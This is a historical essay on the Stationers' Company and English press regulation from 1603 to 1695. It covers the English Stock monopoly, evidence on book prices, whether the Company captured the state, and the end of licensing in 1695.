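In 1603 the Company itself became a major patentee. The Stationers' Company's *Print, Profit and People* (2021) describes how two grants from James I set up the English Stock, a joint-stock business that combined several printing monopolies and lasted until 1961. The royal grant covered psalters, psalms, almanacs and prognostications, according to The Stationers' Company (2020). Seres, Day, Roberts and Watkins had held patents for much the same classes of book in 1577. Harding, a liveryman of the Company,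 notes that the Stock also held the rights to certain law books and popular classical texts at times. The King's Printer kept the right to print the Bible.

Almanacs were the most dependable part of the business because everyone who relied on one had to buy a new one each year. The Grub Street Project's *The Stationers' Company* quotes the historian William St Clair, who called the monopoly a right to take a rent every year in perpetuity. The monopoly extended to everything people used a calendar for.

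Members of the Company bought shares in the Stock and received its profits as dividends. Shares came in three classes, for the assistants (the members of the governing court), the livery and the yeomanry. Outsiders could not buy in, though a Stationer's widow could hold a share. The Court of Assistants appointed a board to run the business, made up of the Master, the wardens and six stock-keepers, two for each class of share. The board met at least once a month, and a paid treasurer looked after the warehouse. Shareholders did not need to own a press, so a bookseller who did no printing could draw the same kind of income that Flower had drawn from the grammar.

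The Stock tied the Company's leaders to the monopoly more tightly than the old patents had. In the 1560s, the wardens who searched printing houses happened to hold patents. Now the Master and wardens sat on the Stock's board because of their office, and the court that judged members' disputes also appointed that board. When searchers looked for pirated almanacs, they were protecting their own dividends. The monopoly also would not pass to somebody else when a holder died, because the Company took its grant to be perpetual. The almanac monopoly lasted until 1775.

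The Stock also changed the target of complaints. The petitioners of 1577 could point to ten named men, two of whom were not Stationers. After 1603, a poor printer who objected to the almanac monopoly was objecting to his own Company and to a fund that supported people like him. The King had made the grant "for the benefit of the poore" of the Company, and the patentees had described the titles they gave up in 1584 in the same way. Harding writes that the Stock gave money or printing work to widows and also helped apprentices and the poor.

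The Stock did relieve the poor, but they did not own it. Harding describes the shareholders as all leading Stationers or their widows. The yeomanry shares must also have brought in some junior members, although a journeyman looking for work probably could not afford one. The Stock provided such men with charity and occasional work, much as the surrendered titles had, and senior members still decided how much of each they got.

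### What did the patents do to prices?

Complaints about high prices were common throughout the disputes of the 1570s and 1580s, but they included few figures. *Scintilla, or, A light broken into darke warehouses*, a four-page tract for Parliament, provided some in 1641. Library catalogues attribute it to Michael Sparke, a London bookseller. The tract goes through the monopolies book by book and compares what their owners charged with what the books had cost before or cost elsewhere. *Lesson 241 Assessing the Printed History of the King James Text* (Ross, 2024) reproduces long extracts.

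Sparke's best evidence concerns the Bible. In 1629 the Cambridge printers, who had a privilege of their own, published a large folio Bible and sold it for 10 shillings in unbound sheets. The King's Printers in London put six printing houses to work at once on a rival folio, which they sold for 5 shillings. Sparke says they would otherwise have charged at least 12. They also cut the price of their smaller quarto Bible from 9 shillings to 5.

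The King's Printers' price of 5 shillings is not good evidence that the monopoly had more than doubled the price of a Bible. Sparke says that they cut their prices to "overthrow the Cambridge Printing", so they may have been selling below cost, at a price no one could have kept up. Cambridge's price of 10 shillings is a better guide, since a new entrant presumably hoped to make money. Compared with the 12 to 14 shillings that Sparke gives for a London folio without competition, it implies that the monopoly added between 20 and 40 percent. Even that may be too low, because Cambridge faced only one competitor and did not need to charge as little as possible.

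Sparke also described how the King's Printers kept others out. They had supplied Edinburgh booksellers with London Bibles for less than they charged in London, on the understanding that the Scots would not print their own. In Dublin they sold their stock and patent to the bookseller William Bladen on terms that let him print only what they allowed. Sparke said that at least 12,000 quarto Bibles with notes had been printed in Holland. Many came to England, where the King's Printers seized them from the importers and then, he said, sold them.

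Sparke knew about the seizures because he was one of the importers. He had brought in large numbers of Dutch Bibles and sold them well below the London price. Robert Barker, then the King's Printer, obtained a warrant to search the ports for them. Sparke brought a trespass suit against the men who took his books, and he ordered more. He stood to gain if Parliament abolished the patent, and he wrote when Parliament was hostile to monopolies. His remarks about poor subjects eating brown bread to fill "the sleeping Stationers belly with Venison and Sacke" are advocacy.

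The prices he reported deserve more trust than the motives he gave for them. He was writing for Parliament in a city full of booksellers who knew what a Bible had cost in 1629, and he offered to prove everything he said, so a false figure would have been easy to expose. But he could choose his examples, and as a seller of cheap imports he had no reason to mention books whose prices had stayed level. His strongest figures are also for the King's Printers' Bibles, so they don't show how much the English Stock added to the price of an almanac.

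Edward Arber, who edited the Company's registers in the nineteenth century, accepted the tract as good evidence that book prices had risen steadily. He attributed the rise partly to the country's growing wealth but mainly to monopolies and "rigging the market". His judgment rests on Sparke's figures, so it does not confirm them independently. Most prices in England had risen over the previous century, so the increases alone are weak evidence of monopoly pricing. The sudden fall in 1629 is stronger evidence, because general inflation cannot explain why a Bible became cheaper as soon as somebody else printed one.

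George Abbot, Archbishop of Canterbury and one of the translators of the King James Bible, had no commercial interest in the book trade, and he complained that Bible printing had got worse. Bible printers had once employed learned correctors and used fine paper, he recalled, but now the paper was bad, boys set the type, and the man who held the monopoly cared for nothing but "gaine, gaine, gaine". The Cambridge folios of 1629 and 1638 were much better printed than anything the King's Printers had managed. However, protected profits from Bible printing later paid for many of the learned books at Oxford and Cambridge that could never have covered their own costs.

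Cheap imported Bibles also contained errors. William Kilburne, who campaigned for accurate Bibles in the 1650s, examined a Dutch edition imported in 1656 with a false London title page. He found thirty serious errors in part of Genesis alone, including a verse missing the word "not". Parliament had tried to prevent such errors in August 1645 by banning the sale of imported Bibles until its Assembly of Divines had checked and approved them.

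## Did the Stationers capture the state, or did the state use them?

The patent holders had money at stake in the press laws, but that does not prove they shaped the laws. In 1586, 1637 and 1643 the authorities strengthened the Company's hold on the trade. The Company's leaders may have obtained these laws for themselves, or bishops, ministers and members of Parliament may have wanted them anyway. Which explanation historians favor depends partly on how they read the charter of 1557, which first gave the Company power over printing.

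### A monopoly in exchange for a censor

In the familiar account, the charter was a bargain in which Mary I gave the Stationers a monopoly on printing and they policed the press for her. Harry Ransom, whom Deazley quotes as an example, wrote that Mary's purpose was "to provide means of regulating the press". The bibliographer A. W. Pollard held that the Queen and her husband Philip had stated their motive truthfully, so historians need not look for another. Patterson left open who first proposed the charter, but thought Mary granted it to get an effective agency for censorship. The account is still current. Robertson, in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, calls the relationship "symbiotic", and the Stationers' Company says on its website that Mary and Philip were keen to control a potentially subversive technology.

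The main evidence that the state used the Stationers is the charter's preamble, which complains of seditious and heretical books, for which Mary promised a "suitable remedy". Her other actions are consistent with this. Less than three weeks after reaching London in 1553, she condemned printers who published false books for profit, as Smyth recounts in *23153.8; 19897.7; 15635*, a review of Peter Blayney's history of the early Company. She also granted the charter during a purge of the printers who had prospered under her Protestant half-brother, Edward VI. Neville (2021), in *The Stationers' Company and Constraints on English Printing*, also suggests a practical motive: complete control of printing was impossible, and Mary's government may have been glad to hand the task to someone else.

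### An ordinary guild charter

The Stationers were seeking a charter long before Mary wanted a censor. They petitioned Henry VIII unsuccessfully in 1542, eleven years before she came to the throne. Neville, drawing on Blayney, thinks the petition probably failed because of rivalry among the London companies. The Haberdashers, Salters, Grocers, Barber-Surgeons and Drapers all had members who printed, and some of those members held royal monopolies on profitable books, so a printing monopoly for the Stationers would have threatened them all.

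Three historians use facts like these to support a different account, which puts the trade first. John Feather called the charter "a perfectly regular transaction for the benefit of the gild of stationers", and assumed the Stationers had started it. D. M. Loades thought the Crown dealt with printers much as it dealt with any other trade, and that printers cared more about profit than propaganda. Cyndia Clegg describes the tie between Crown and Company as "a relationship of property", in which the Crown gave economic benefits in return for loyalty. Ian Gadd, who has written a short history of the Company, also puts the trade first. He says members were now safe from outside competition but still had to settle who owned which text, and copyright grew out of those disputes.

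Part of the evidence for this view is that Mary did not act as if the charter had given her a censor. In June 1558, thirteen months after the charter, she put people who possessed heretical books under martial law and complained that some of those books still came from secret presses in England. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a ruler can set up a censor and then find that it does not work.

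Elizabeth I then confirmed the charter in 1559 in almost the same words, including the promise to defend the doctrine of "Holy Mother Church", although she was restoring Protestantism. Clegg doubts that Elizabeth would have confirmed the Company so readily if its purpose had been to censor Protestants. Patterson takes the same confirmation to mean that Elizabeth wanted the help that Mary had wanted. He has a point, because a guild that searches shops for whatever the government currently forbids is as useful to a Protestant queen as to a Catholic one. But Elizabeth's officials left that wording in place, so they cannot have thought the preamble mattered much, and the familiar account relies heavily on it.

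Blayney (2013), in *The Stationers' Company and the Printers of London, 1501–1557*, stresses that before the charter no official document had given the Stationers, as a company, any authority over printed books. As Smyth reports his argument, the charter let the Stationers "enforce their new commercial monopoly", while for the Crown it was part of a broader attempt to regulate printing. That seems right, and it settles much of the dispute, since a grant can serve both those who ask for it and the ruler who makes it. The remaining question is whether the Crown chartered the Company mainly to censor books. If it did, official licensing should have become routine soon afterwards.

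### How often did officials license books?

Official licensing did not become routine for almost thirty years. W. W. Greg, who studied the Company's registers in the 1940s, found about fifty official licences among some 1,600 entries between 1557 and 1571, or about 3 percent. The earliest, from the Bishop of London, dates from 1560–61, after Elizabeth's Injunctions had made licensing a general duty. The Archbishop of Canterbury first appears in 1564–65, licensing a chronicle by John Stow. Clegg's count agrees with Greg's, showing official approval for 3 percent of entries in the 1560s, 7 percent in the 1570s and 42 percent in the 1580s.

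These percentages make the system look laxer than it was. Of the books approved in the 1560s, 72 percent dealt with religion or politics, and most of the others were in foreign languages or were translations of living European authors. In the 1570s, religion and politics made up 60 percent. Clegg infers that the Stationers thought the rule applied only to these kinds of books, and bishops had little reason to review a school grammar. The share of religious and political books printed without review would be a better measure of laxity, but Greg's and Clegg's figures don't include it. Some approvals may also be missing from the register.

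Greg estimated that Stationers entered between 60 and 70 percent of the books printed in London from 1576 to 1640 in the register, and Deazley argues that licensing therefore affected an even smaller part of the press than the entries suggest. This correction hardly matters for the early years, because Clegg found that the number of entries closely matched the number of books in print in the 1560s and 1570s, and that the two diverged only at the end of the 1570s.

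The increase in the 1580s probably came late in the decade. In 1585, according to Deazley, only 13 percent of the entries named an official who had approved the book. Stationers entered thirty works in 1585–86, compared with an average of 147 a year between 1576 and 1640. The figure for the whole decade was 42 percent, so the later years must have been far higher. The obvious cause is the decree of June 1586, and licensing had apparently been rare before then because nobody insisted on it.

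Elizabeth's government mostly acted against books after they had been published. Parliament passed eleven statutes on treason and sedition during her reign, including one in 1581 that made writing or printing seditious matter punishable by death. The Queen also issued eleven proclamations against offensive works, and Clegg found that these covered most of the texts the authorities censored. Clegg estimates that under James I, fewer than one book in a hundred led to any attempt to suppress it or to punish its author or printer. This could mean that the press was fairly free, or that authors and printers knew what to avoid.

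William Prynne's attack on the theatre, *Histrio-Mastix*, illustrates how little the Company screened books before publication. The Stationers' Company (2021) reproduces the book's 1630 register entry. The book came out in 1633, while Charles I's queen was rehearsing a part in a play. Prynne was sent to prison and the pillory, where the executioner cropped his ears. In 1634 the Company's court had the entry crossed out.

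The revisionists, then, have the better evidence about what happened in practice. But their finding doesn't explain why the Crown kept adding to the Company's powers in later laws if it got so little censorship from the Company.

### 1586: "knowne men"

Part of the answer is that the Stationers lobbied the state. In October 1584 the Company's wardens got permission to spend money to procure an Act "or any good aucthorytie" to protect its commercial interests. On 4 May 1586, three months after Robert Bourne had asked for a common-law trial of the patents, the patent holders petitioned the Privy Council to let them keep their patents.

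They began with costs. The first printer of a book had to pay for "the Authors paynes" and other expenses, whereas a second printer got the text for nothing and could charge less. He could also improve on the first edition with notes, tables or better paper. They warned that if anyone could do this, nobody would print a book first, and there would soon be no new books.

This is a good argument for protecting new books, but the pirates had mostly printed old ones, such as the ABC, for which nobody was still paying an author. A Stationer who did pay for a new work could already secure it by entering it in the register, so the argument supported Stationers' copyright much better than it supported royal patents.

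The patent holders also appealed to the Council's fears. They argued that if every man could print, heresies, treasons and seditious libels would spread too often, whereas "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided." Deazley thinks this was the first time the Stationers had presented themselves as guardians of the press. The Council had reason to listen, because a few presses with known owners are easier to watch. But it could identify printers without granting them patents. The decree that followed seven weeks later required everyone with a press to register it, which would have met the danger even if the patents had been abolished.

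Carpenter and Moss's test for capture begins with the public interest. Bourne and his fellow printers offered a version of it that others could check, arguing that open printing of lawful books would make them cheaper and better. Policy moved away from open printing, though not far on patents, since the decree only confirmed existing ones. Clegg calls the decree "extraordinarily conservative" and, in the same passage, a triumph for the Company and the privileged printers. The halt to new presses and the state's backing for the Company's ordinances were larger changes, and both suited the established firms.

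The Stationers' intent and actions are unusually well documented, but it is harder to show that they caused the decree, because other people were also pressing for a new law. Seven of Elizabeth's eleven proclamations against books date from 1570 to 1583, when Puritans attacked her Church in print and Catholic exiles published an English New Testament. In 1577 the lawyer William Lambarde was commissioned to draft a stricter press law. His plan, revised in 1580, would have given licensing to a board of three churchmen, the recorder of London (the City's senior law officer), four teachers of law from the Inns of Court and four others. Archbishop Whitgift, who stood to lose his control of licensing, proposed that only he and the Bishop of London should license books. The Queen preferred his scheme, and it became the licensing article of the decree.

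So the Company's leaders did not cause the censorship in the decree of 1586, but they did want its trade rules. They set aside money to obtain them, used a security argument that did not really support them, and succeeded within weeks. Feather called unrest in the trade the only reason for the decree, which Deazley rejects, pointing to the religious controversy. Of the three laws, the decree comes closest to capture. However, an alarmed Privy Council might have limited the presses without any prompting, and this is hard to disprove without knowing the councillors' own reasons.

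The winners were also only part of the industry. Printers without patents had spent nine years asking the same government for the opposite result.

### 1637: a motive but little evidence

Part of the book trade had wanted a cap on printers for a generation before Star Chamber's 1637 decree set one at twenty. In a 1604 broadsheet, *The humble petition of the stationers, printers and booke-sellers*, the Stationers' Company asked for support for a bill to limit the number of master printers. The decree's rules on entrance and imports were also worth money to the Stationers.

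Benefits alone do not prove capture, and a 33-year-old petition is poor evidence of who sought the decree. The evidence that part of the decree had a political cause is better. Prynne, a Puritan critic of the bishops, had his ears cropped for a second time in the year of the decree. Mendle (1995), in *De facto freedom, de facto authority*, thinks two of the decree's articles were probably a response to the printing in London of works by Prynne and two other Puritan critics of the bishops, John Bastwick and Henry Burton.

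Some of the rules went against the Company's interests. Bishops chose new master printers, for example, and every reprint needed a fresh licence. A Company that controlled the drafting would hardly have asked for either rule. Historians also disagree about how much the Stationers mattered to political control of the press before 1640. Sheila Lambert thinks they played a small part, while Mendle says he has learned much from her work but does not go as far. On this evidence the charge of capture fails, because nothing shows that the Company's efforts produced the decree.

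### 1643: the Remonstrance

When Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, the Company lost the court that had punished its competitors. The number of items published each year rose from 625 in 1639 to 3,666 in 1642 (Dobranski 2012, *Principle and Politics in Milton's Areopagitica*). Journeymen opened their own printing shops, masters ignored the limits on apprentices, and few people bothered to enter their titles in the Company's register.

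The Company began looking for a new protector before Star Chamber closed. In March 1641 a committee of the House of Lords authorised it to search for unlicensed books, and Mendle thinks the Company probably asked for the order as cover for what it was already doing. That October the Master and wardens complained to the Lords that the operators of a secret press in Holborn had defied the Company's searchers. The complaint based the right of search on the Lords' own orders in March and on constant usage since printing came to England. It did not mention the charter, the Crown or Star Chamber, all of which had become embarrassing to rely on.

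The Stationers made their fullest case in the *Humble Remonstrance* of April 1643. A note on the bookseller George Thomason's copy names Henry Parker, a writer on Parliament's side, as the author, and library catalogues also credit Parker, listing the work as *To the High Court of Parliament*. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley, 2008) sets out its argument in two parts.

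The first part of the Remonstrance offered Parliament the Company's help in policing books. It argued that the country needed "severe Examiners" to license useful books and suppress harmful ones, and that nobody could prosecute offenders as effectively as Stationers. But the Company could do this only if its trade was orderly. It compared itself, when it had too many printers, to an overstocked field, where hungry cattle break through the fence when the grass runs out. Poor printers would likewise turn to illegal work. The Remonstrance therefore pressed for limits on apprentices and printing houses to control sedition.

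In the second part, the Stationers asked for "propriety in copies", meaning ownership of the right to print particular texts. Parliament had grown hostile to monopolies, so they had to explain why theirs was different. They said that books were not necessities like food and clothing, and that many were rarities of use to only a few people. Property in copies would make books "more plentiful and cheap", they argued, while letting any printer print any book would discourage authors, many of whom lived on the proceeds of their copies while they studied. They added that some widows and orphans had inherited copies and had nothing else, and that the law should protect "the production of the Brain" as carefully as goods or chattels. The legal historian Oren Bracha regards this as the first substantial claim that copyright should work like other property, at a time when the law was nowhere near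 treating it that way.

Several of these claims do not match how the trade worked. The Company's most dependable income came from psalters and almanacs, which were common and useful to many people. Authors could not own copies under the Company's rules, so any benefit they received came from selling a manuscript to a Stationer. Output had also risen almost sixfold while property in copies was at its weakest. The Stationers could fairly answer that most of the increase was in cheap pamphlets, and that a long scholarly book still needed an investor who could be sure of a return.

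Parliament passed its ordinance in June, two months after the Remonstrance. In 1644 John Milton accused the Stationers of having shaped it for their own profit. His *Speech for the Liberty of Unlicensed Printing*, better known as *Areopagitica*, raises the suspicion of "fraud" by "old patentees and monopolizers in the trade of bookselling". Milton wrote that they had talked of protecting the Company's poor and each man's right to his own copy, but wanted power over their neighbours. The radical pamphleteer Richard Overton also criticized the Stationers. His mock title page, reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Tracts on Liberty by the Levellers and their Critics Vol. 5*, announced that his book was licensed "but not Entered into the Stationers Monopole".

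Milton had a grievance against the Company, which had complained to the House of Commons in August 1644 about unlicensed books, including his tract in favour of divorce. Dobranski thinks this trouble helps explain why Milton waited more than a year to attack the ordinance. Milton offered his charge against the Stationers as a suspicion and gave no proof, but the Remonstrance supports much of it. The Stationers petitioned Parliament, pleading for widows, orphans and property in copies while asking for power over the rest of the trade.

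It is less certain that the Stationers caused the ordinance, because Parliament was already trying to control the press. In January 1642 it had forbidden printers to publish anything without the author's name and consent. That August it banned false or scandalous pamphlets about its own proceedings and let the Stationers seize the presses that produced them. In March 1643, a month before the Remonstrance, it extended the ban to all scandalous pamphlets. None of these orders worked well, so members of both Houses had good reason to try licensing next.

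The Company also did not get everything it had asked for. The ordinance set no limit on apprentices or printing houses, although the Remonstrance had presented those limits as essential. Dobranski finds that licensing under this Parliament seems never to have been strictly enforced, which is why the Company was complaining again in 1644.

Mutual dependence describes the relationship between Parliament and the Stationers better than capture does. Parliament needed people who could recognise a printer's type and find a hidden press, and the Stationers needed Parliament's power to punish pirates. Mendle calls the ordinance the result of their "joint efforts", after each side had spent two years learning what the other could offer.

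The argument for capture is strongest for the protection of copies, the one part of the ordinance that Parliament might not have enacted unprompted. Yet Milton exempted from his attack the part that "preserves justly every mans Copy to himselfe", along with the provision for the poor. He wanted Parliament to repeal licensing, the part Parliament itself had the most reasons to want.

### Parties and judges

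After 1660 the Company faced the opposite criticism, that it suppressed too little. In 1663 Roger L'Estrange published *Considerations and Proposals in Order to the Regulation of the Press*, the tract that in effect won him the post of Surveyor. He doubted that the government could rely on the Stationers at all. Deazley quotes the scholar Jody Greene's summary of L'Estrange's view, that the people undermining control of the press were its supposed allies, the Company's own printers and booksellers.

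Richard Atkyns made the same complaint to the King and Parliament a year later in *The Original and Growth of Printing* (1664). The Stationers were "both Parties and Judges," he wrote, since only they were in a position to break the licensing law and Parliament had put them in charge of enforcing it. He argued that punishing themselves would take more self-denial than anyone could expect of them. He said the Company had brought in few or none of the many scandalous books printed since the Act of 1662.

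The Society of Printers, a group of working printers, gave a more detailed explanation in *A Brief Discourse Concerning Printing and Printers* (1663). It said that booksellers had taken over the Company, with hardly one printer to every ten others in its government. Booksellers did not understand printing, so they had to take printers along when they searched. Those printers had no reason to look hard, because the booksellers would claim the credit for anything found, win new privileges and use them to keep printers down. The Society admitted that such a printer had grounds to do the work "either not at all, or but by halfs".

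All of these critics had something to gain. L'Estrange wanted the job of policing the press. Atkyns claimed the royal patent for law books, and said he had spent twenty-three years and more than £1,000 defending it in court. He argued that Henry VI had paid to smuggle a printer out of Haarlem, which would make the craft the Crown's property, and he admitted that he told the story partly "as a Friend to myself". The printers wanted to break away from the Company. In November 1660 some of them had asked Charles II for a company of their own, calling it the only means of preventing seditious and heretical books, an argument similar to the one the patent holders made in 1586.

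Their shared diagnosis is still believable because it follows from how the Company earned its money. A pirated psalter took sales from the English Stock, while an unlicensed attack on the bishops did not, and a Stationer might be selling the attack himself. The Company therefore had a strong reason to use its powers against piracy and a weak one to use them against sedition. This fits what happened at York in 1567, when the Company's searchers came back with a list of prayer books.

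This evidence weakens the familiar account, in which the Crown got an effective censor in return for what it gave the Company, but it does not rule out capture. An industry that accepts public powers for a public purpose and then uses them mainly for itself comes close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms keep rules from being enforced. That description could fit both the 1640s and the 1660s if the Company had also been able to stop the government from reacting.

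The Company was not able to capture the state. The Act of 1662 ended its control of searching, and L'Estrange's relations with it stayed bad until he left office in 1688. Sir William Morice, a secretary of state who had urged the Commons to hurry the Act through, approved Atkyns's attack on the Stationers for printing two years later.

In the 1680s Charles II called in the charters of English boroughs and London livery companies, and in 1684 he reissued the Stationers' charter with royal power over the appointment of their senior officers. The policy targeted political opponents in general and had no special connection with printing, but it shows that the Crown, rather than the Company, could rewrite the terms of the charter. The Stationers got their old charter back only after the revolution of 1688, when William and Mary revoked Charles's version.

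## Did objections to monopoly end licensing in 1695, and did the trade open up?

Even after regaining their old charter, the Stationers relied on the Licensing Act of 1662 for power over people outside the Company, and the Act was temporary. Parliament revived it in 1685 for seven years and renewed it in 1693 for only one year, each time adding the period to the end of the following session. The Act would then expire unless the Commons, the Lords and the King all agreed to continue it.

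The expiry clause made the Act much easier to end, because a majority in either House could block its renewal. Repealing a permanent Act would have required the agreement of both Houses and the King. In April 1695 the Lords wanted to keep the Act and the Commons did not, so a permanent Act would have survived.

But an expired Act could be revived, as this one was after it lapsed in 1679. Deazley notes that Charles II had filled part of that gap in May 1680 with a proclamation suppressing unlicensed newsbooks. The expiry clause explains how the Commons could end licensing without the Lords' agreement, but not why they wanted to or why licensing never returned.

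### The traders' complaint of 1693

On 17 February 1693 Richard Hopkins presented the Commons with a petition from independent printers, booksellers and bookbinders, according to Kazan's *Liberating the Press* (2023). Their printed case, *Reasons humbly offered to be considered*, asked for "Freedom of Trade in Lawful Books" and severe penalties for seditious ones, which was much the same as what the rebels of the 1580s had wanted.

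The traders objected mainly to the English Stock. They wrote that James I had granted its monopolies to the whole Company, but that the Company's leaders had kept most members out and paid themselves more than 12 percent a year for thirty years. Almanacs that could have sold at a good profit for a penny were selling for threepence, they said, and this cost the public at least £1,500 a year. At an overcharge of twopence a copy, that implies annual sales of at least 180,000 almanacs.

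They also accused the patent holders of seizing English books printed in Holland, selling them, and then seizing the same copies again from the buyers. John Jekyll, who was caught with about twenty-five Bibles, owed 6s 8d twice for each volume because the Bible and the Psalms bound into it belonged to different patent holders. The penalties come to about £17, and with costs he paid about £50.

A pamphlet on the other side, *Reasons for Reviving and Continuing the Act for the Regulation of Printing*, which Kazan attributes to James Harrington, confirms some of this. Harrington acknowledged and defended the judgment against Jekyll, and said the Company took penalties only from "incorrigible Pirates". He did not answer the charge that the Company resold what it seized. Michael Sparke had made the same charge against the King's Printers half a century earlier. Harrington wrote that the Stock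 had yielded only 4 or 5 percent in some years and gave £200 a year to the poor of the trade, but neither side published accounts.

The two sides also disagreed about Oxford, where the Company had recently taken over the university's printing. The traders said that the previous printers had sold books at a third of the patent holders' price, and that the takeover had turned more than 35,000 unfinished Bibles into waste paper. Harrington replied that those printers' Bibles were barely legible and so carelessly printed that negatives had become affirmatives. Both accounts could be true, since the Bibles may have been both cheap and badly printed.

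The traders asked Parliament to narrow licensing rather than abolish it. They proposed exempting books on subjects such as cookery, farming, medicine and mathematics, which could hardly harm the government. They also wanted to reverse the penalties in the Act they were criticising, so that seditious books would carry a fixed fine for each copy and patent holders would have to rely on the ordinary law. They took the Act's penalties as a sign of what its sponsors had cared about.

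Harrington predicted that without the Act the government would have to strain the law to suppress libels, that lawsuits over the ownership of copies would multiply, and that Dutch printers would ruin hundreds of English families. The traders predicted that a free trade would employ more than twice as many printers in England.

Three days after the petition, the House of Commons voted 99 to 80 to include the Licensing Act in a bill renewing several expiring laws. In March the Lords rejected an amendment to allow unlicensed printing of any book that named its author and printer. In a formal protest quoted by Kazan, some Lords complained that the Act left all learning to the will of "a mercenary, and perhaps ignorant, Licenser", destroyed authors' property and set up monopolies. They also objected that officers could search peers' houses without anyone first swearing an oath.

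So Parliament had heard nearly the whole case against monopoly in 1693, and had renewed the Act anyway.

### Locke's memorandum

The philosopher John Locke had been making a similar case in private. His friend Edward Clarke was MP for Taunton, and the two of them formed a small political group called the College with the lawyer John Freke. When the Act came up for renewal in 1693, Locke urged Clarke to "have some care of book-buyers as well as all of booksellers" (Deazley 2008, *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*).

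Locke was thinking of Latin authors. The Stationers held exclusive rights to many of them, and the Act banned imports of any book that someone in England had the sole right to print. So a scholar who wanted a text of Virgil or Ovid had to pay the Company's price for its edition, even if a Dutch printer had published a more accurate one with better notes. Locke had lived in Holland from 1683 to 1688 and knew the quality of its printers' work. He also had a personal interest, since in 1691 he was arranging a new edition of Aesop and wanted good type and paper for it.

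In late 1694 or early 1695 Locke objected to the Act in a memorandum, more than half of which dealt with the price and quality of editions of ancient authors. He called the Stationers "lazy" and "ignorant", and thought it absurd that anyone could claim to own the works of writers who had lived before printing existed. For texts bought from living authors, Locke suggested limiting the publisher's right to 50 or 70 years from the author's death or from first publication.

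But Locke began with censorship. The Act banned "heretical" and "offensive" books without defining either word, and he asked whether the motion of the Earth might turn out to be heresy. He saw no reason why people should not be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and to answer for it afterwards as they would for speech. He wanted every book to name a printer or bookseller, who would be liable for its contents unless he could produce the person who had supplied them.

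Locke wanted to be rid of the licenser as well as the monopoly, although he wrote more about bad editions of the classics than about liberty. Some later historians thought he would have accepted a replacement law with some licensing before publication. *Locke the Censor, Locke the Anti-Censor* (Kemp, 2019) reports that Mark Goldie has corrected this view, and Locke's memorandum supports Goldie.

### The Commons' eighteen reasons

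On 11 February 1695 the House of Commons refused to continue the Act, without a recorded vote. The Lords put it back into the bill that renewed other expiring laws. A Commons committee then drew up eighteen reasons for rejecting it again, which Clarke presented and the Commons approved on 17 April. The table sorts these reasons by their main complaint.

| Subject | Reasons | What the Commons objected to |
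|---|---|---|
| Trade | 12 | Import rules (four reasons); limits and duties on printers, sellers, binders and smiths (five); royal patents (two); the Company's control of the register (one) |
| Undefined powers | 3 | No set fee for a licence; no definition of "offensive" books; no clear limit on punishments short of death or maiming |
| Searches | 1 | Searches of any house, by day or night, on a messenger's suspicion |
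| Other | 2 | Failure to stop seditious books; the special exemption for John Streater |

The licence fee could count as a trade matter, making thirteen, but no reasonable way of sorting the list changes its balance. Many of the objections were practical. A customs officer could lose his post for opening a packet of books without a Stationer and a scholar present, although he could not know it held books until he opened it. The Act set no deadline for the Stationer or the scholar to arrive, so an importer's stock might rot on the quay. A bookbinder faced heavy penalties for stitching a pirated book, yet had no way to tell who had printed it.

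None of the eighteen reasons defends free expression. The complaint about the word "offensive" comes closest. The Commons observed that books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive if James II had kept his throne. This is a good argument against giving a licenser a vague standard, but a precise list of forbidden doctrines would have answered it.

The historian Macaulay, whom Kazan quotes, concluded in the nineteenth century that the Commons "knew not what they were doing", since they objected to details and ignored the principle. He was right about what the text says, but the Commons were writing to persuade the House of Lords, where the bishops sat, and defending unlicensed printing would have been a poor way to do that. When they complained about searches, for example, they pointed out that peers were subject to them too. Clarke also knew Locke's views on the liberty to print,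 but his committee left them out while using much of Locke's trade argument. The list of objections is therefore better evidence of which arguments could win agreement between the two Houses than of what each member privately thought about censorship.

The first reason the Commons gave was that the Act had failed to stop seditious books. They said it set no penalty for printing them, which was an exaggeration, because the Act allowed printers to be barred from the trade for breaking its licensing rules. Their claim that the Act had failed was better supported. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items printed in 1668 and found a licence in only 52, about 11 percent. Kazan infers that the government never meant to license everything, and used a missing licence as a convenient charge against books it disliked for other reasons. Even so, members who saw so many unlicensed books had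 little reason to think the system protected them.

The Lords gave way on 18 April. By then the Act's renewal was one clause in a bill to continue several other laws, and if they had insisted on it they could have lost the rest. Treadwell's *The stationers and the printing acts* dates the Act's expiry to 3 May, when the session closed.

### Politics and the missing replacement

If the case against monopoly was familiar and had failed in 1693, something else must have changed by 1695. Raymond Astbury's 1978 study, which Kazan cites, stresses Locke's influence. Locke's memorandum resembles the Commons' reasons, which supports Astbury's view, though several of those reasons also appear in the traders' pamphlet of 1693.

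Party politics had made licensers look more dangerous. In January 1693 Parliament had the licenser Edmund Bohun dismissed for approving a pamphlet which argued that William and Mary ruled by right of conquest. The Commons still voted to renew the Licensing Act less than a month later. But in December 1694 the Triennial Act required a general election at least every three years, so each party could expect to fight frequent elections, perhaps while a licenser chosen by its opponents controlled the press.

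The government had also found another way to punish printers. In 1693 it prosecuted William Anderton for treason over two pamphlets supporting the exiled James II. The court accepted that printing could be treason, and Anderton was hanged. Kazan suggests that the conviction made ministers less anxious to save the Act. This is plausible, though the Lords' attempt to revive the Act shows that many people in power still wanted it.

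Kazan puts more weight on changes in how England was governed and financed. After the revolution of 1688, judges and members of Parliament grew less willing to accept that the King could grant exclusive trading rights. In *Nightingale v. Bridges* (1689), merchants won a case against the Royal African Company, which had seized their ships to enforce its royal monopoly. In their second reason, the Commons extended this doubt to book patents, questioning whether the Crown had ever had the right to grant them. This helps explain why a familiar complaint was better received, although the Commons had renewed the Act four years after that case.

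Kazan also argues that the Bank of England, founded in 1694, needed a freer press to keep its investors informed. This part of the theory is less convincing as an explanation of the vote, because none of the eighteen reasons mentions public credit or financial news.

On the day the Commons refused to continue the old Act, they also appointed a committee, including Clarke, to draft a new law on printing. Deazley writes that the resulting bill kept licensing for books on religion, law, history and state affairs. Kazan says the bill had no compulsory licensing, and quotes a letter in which Freke and Clarke told Locke that it allowed people to print anything they could lawfully say. The letter is hard to reconcile with Deazley's account, unless the two historians are describing different drafts.

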